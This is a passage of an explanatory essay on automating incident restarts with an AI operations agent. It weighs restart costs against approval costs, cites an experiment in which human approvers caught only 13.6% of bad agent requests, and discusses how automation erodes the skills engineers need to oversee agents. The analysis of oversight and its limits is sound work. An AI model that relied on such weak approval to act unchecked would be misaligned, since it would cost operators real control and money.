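Automation saves money only if a bad restart costs less than $300,000. To justify it when a bad restart costs $2 million, the team would need to show that the failure rate is below 0.15%, which would take about 2,000 restarts without a bad result. Reducing the cost would usually be easier, for example by changing the service so that a restart can't lose unfinished orders.

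The calculation assumes that each minute of the outage costs the same and that the approver would catch every bad restart. The second assumption may make approval look more effective than it is. If approvers caught only 13.6% of bad requests, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, approval would prevent an average of $2,720 in losses per restart in the $2 million case, which is less than the $3,000 it costs. Automation would still be a bad idea, because the company would lose over $17,000 per restart on average with or without approval. The team would have to make the restart safer or the approval better before using the agent for this task.

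The 1% bound is also valid only if future restarts resemble the 300 and the results are independent. Restarts on quiet afternoons are weak evidence of how restarts will go on the busiest sales day of the year. If 200 of the 300 were on one faulty server in a single week, the team has learned much less than it would have from 300 independent restarts.

A new version of the model causes a similar problem, because the 300 results came from the old one. At five restarts a week, a team needs 60 weeks to collect 300, and it may well change models before then. It could keep using the old version for this task, or move more of the decision into fixed checks so that less depends on the model. Many small teams will never collect enough cases, and it is reasonable for them to stop at the approved restart.

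### Whether engineers can still take over

Automatic actions also affect the people who have to step in when the automation fails. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that trying to preserve manual skills artificially is "counterproductive". They want engineers to move from responding to incidents to designing the limits, choosing the verified examples and supervising the agents.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation makes human skill more important. It was mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched an automatic system and took over if it failed. Skills fade without use, so experienced operators who have only been watching may have become inexperienced by the time they take over. They also take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because people learn how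 a system behaves by working on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have the same skills.

AI Operator fits this description closely. It handles routine incidents and escalates those whose cause it can't find. Suppose eight engineers share 100 incidents a year and agents take over the easiest 90. Each engineer then goes from 12 or 13 incidents to one or two, all of them difficult.

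Google's position is stronger than it first appears, because engineers have limited time and gain little from practising a restart that software performs reliably. AI Operator also passes on its whole investigation when it escalates. This helps with another problem Bainbridge identified: someone who takes over suddenly doesn't know the current state of the system. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant's state. But an engineer who reads the agent's history still has to judge whether its reasoning is sound, and the agent has just failed to find the cause.

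Google's plan also depends on skills that it would allow to lapse. Its agents gain more authority by matching mitigations that experts have verified, and experts need experience of incidents to recognise the right mitigation. If future engineers rarely handle incidents, they will be worse at checking these examples, and the evidence for trusting the agents will weaken. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to people who check the output of language models. By the same reasoning, requiring approval doesn't solve the problem, because an approver who never makes changes herself may also lose the ability to recognise a bad one.

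Neither side has measured the effect in IT operations. Bainbridge's evidence came from process control and aviation, and part of it concerned physical control skills that an on-call engineer doesn't need. Google offers no data on how well its engineers perform after a long period of automation. Unfamiliar incidents do still happen, however. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that lasted from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 p.m. the next day. For part of the recovery, engineers had no established procedure and had to work carefully to avoid causing further problems. No list of pre-approved actions would have covered that work, although the outage isn't evidence that anyone had lost skills.

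Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. An operations team could reserve one in five eligible incidents for engineers to handle from start to finish. With 260 restarts a year, that would be 52 incidents. If each took six minutes longer, the practice would cost $156,000 a year. Rehearsals in a test environment are probably cheaper. They can't include faults nobody has thought of, so they should teach general methods of investigation as well as fixes for known faults. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might require the most spending on training. In the example with a $50,000 mistake, automation saves about $650,000 a year (260 × $2,500), and the team should subtract the cost of practice before deciding whether the automatic restart is worthwhile.
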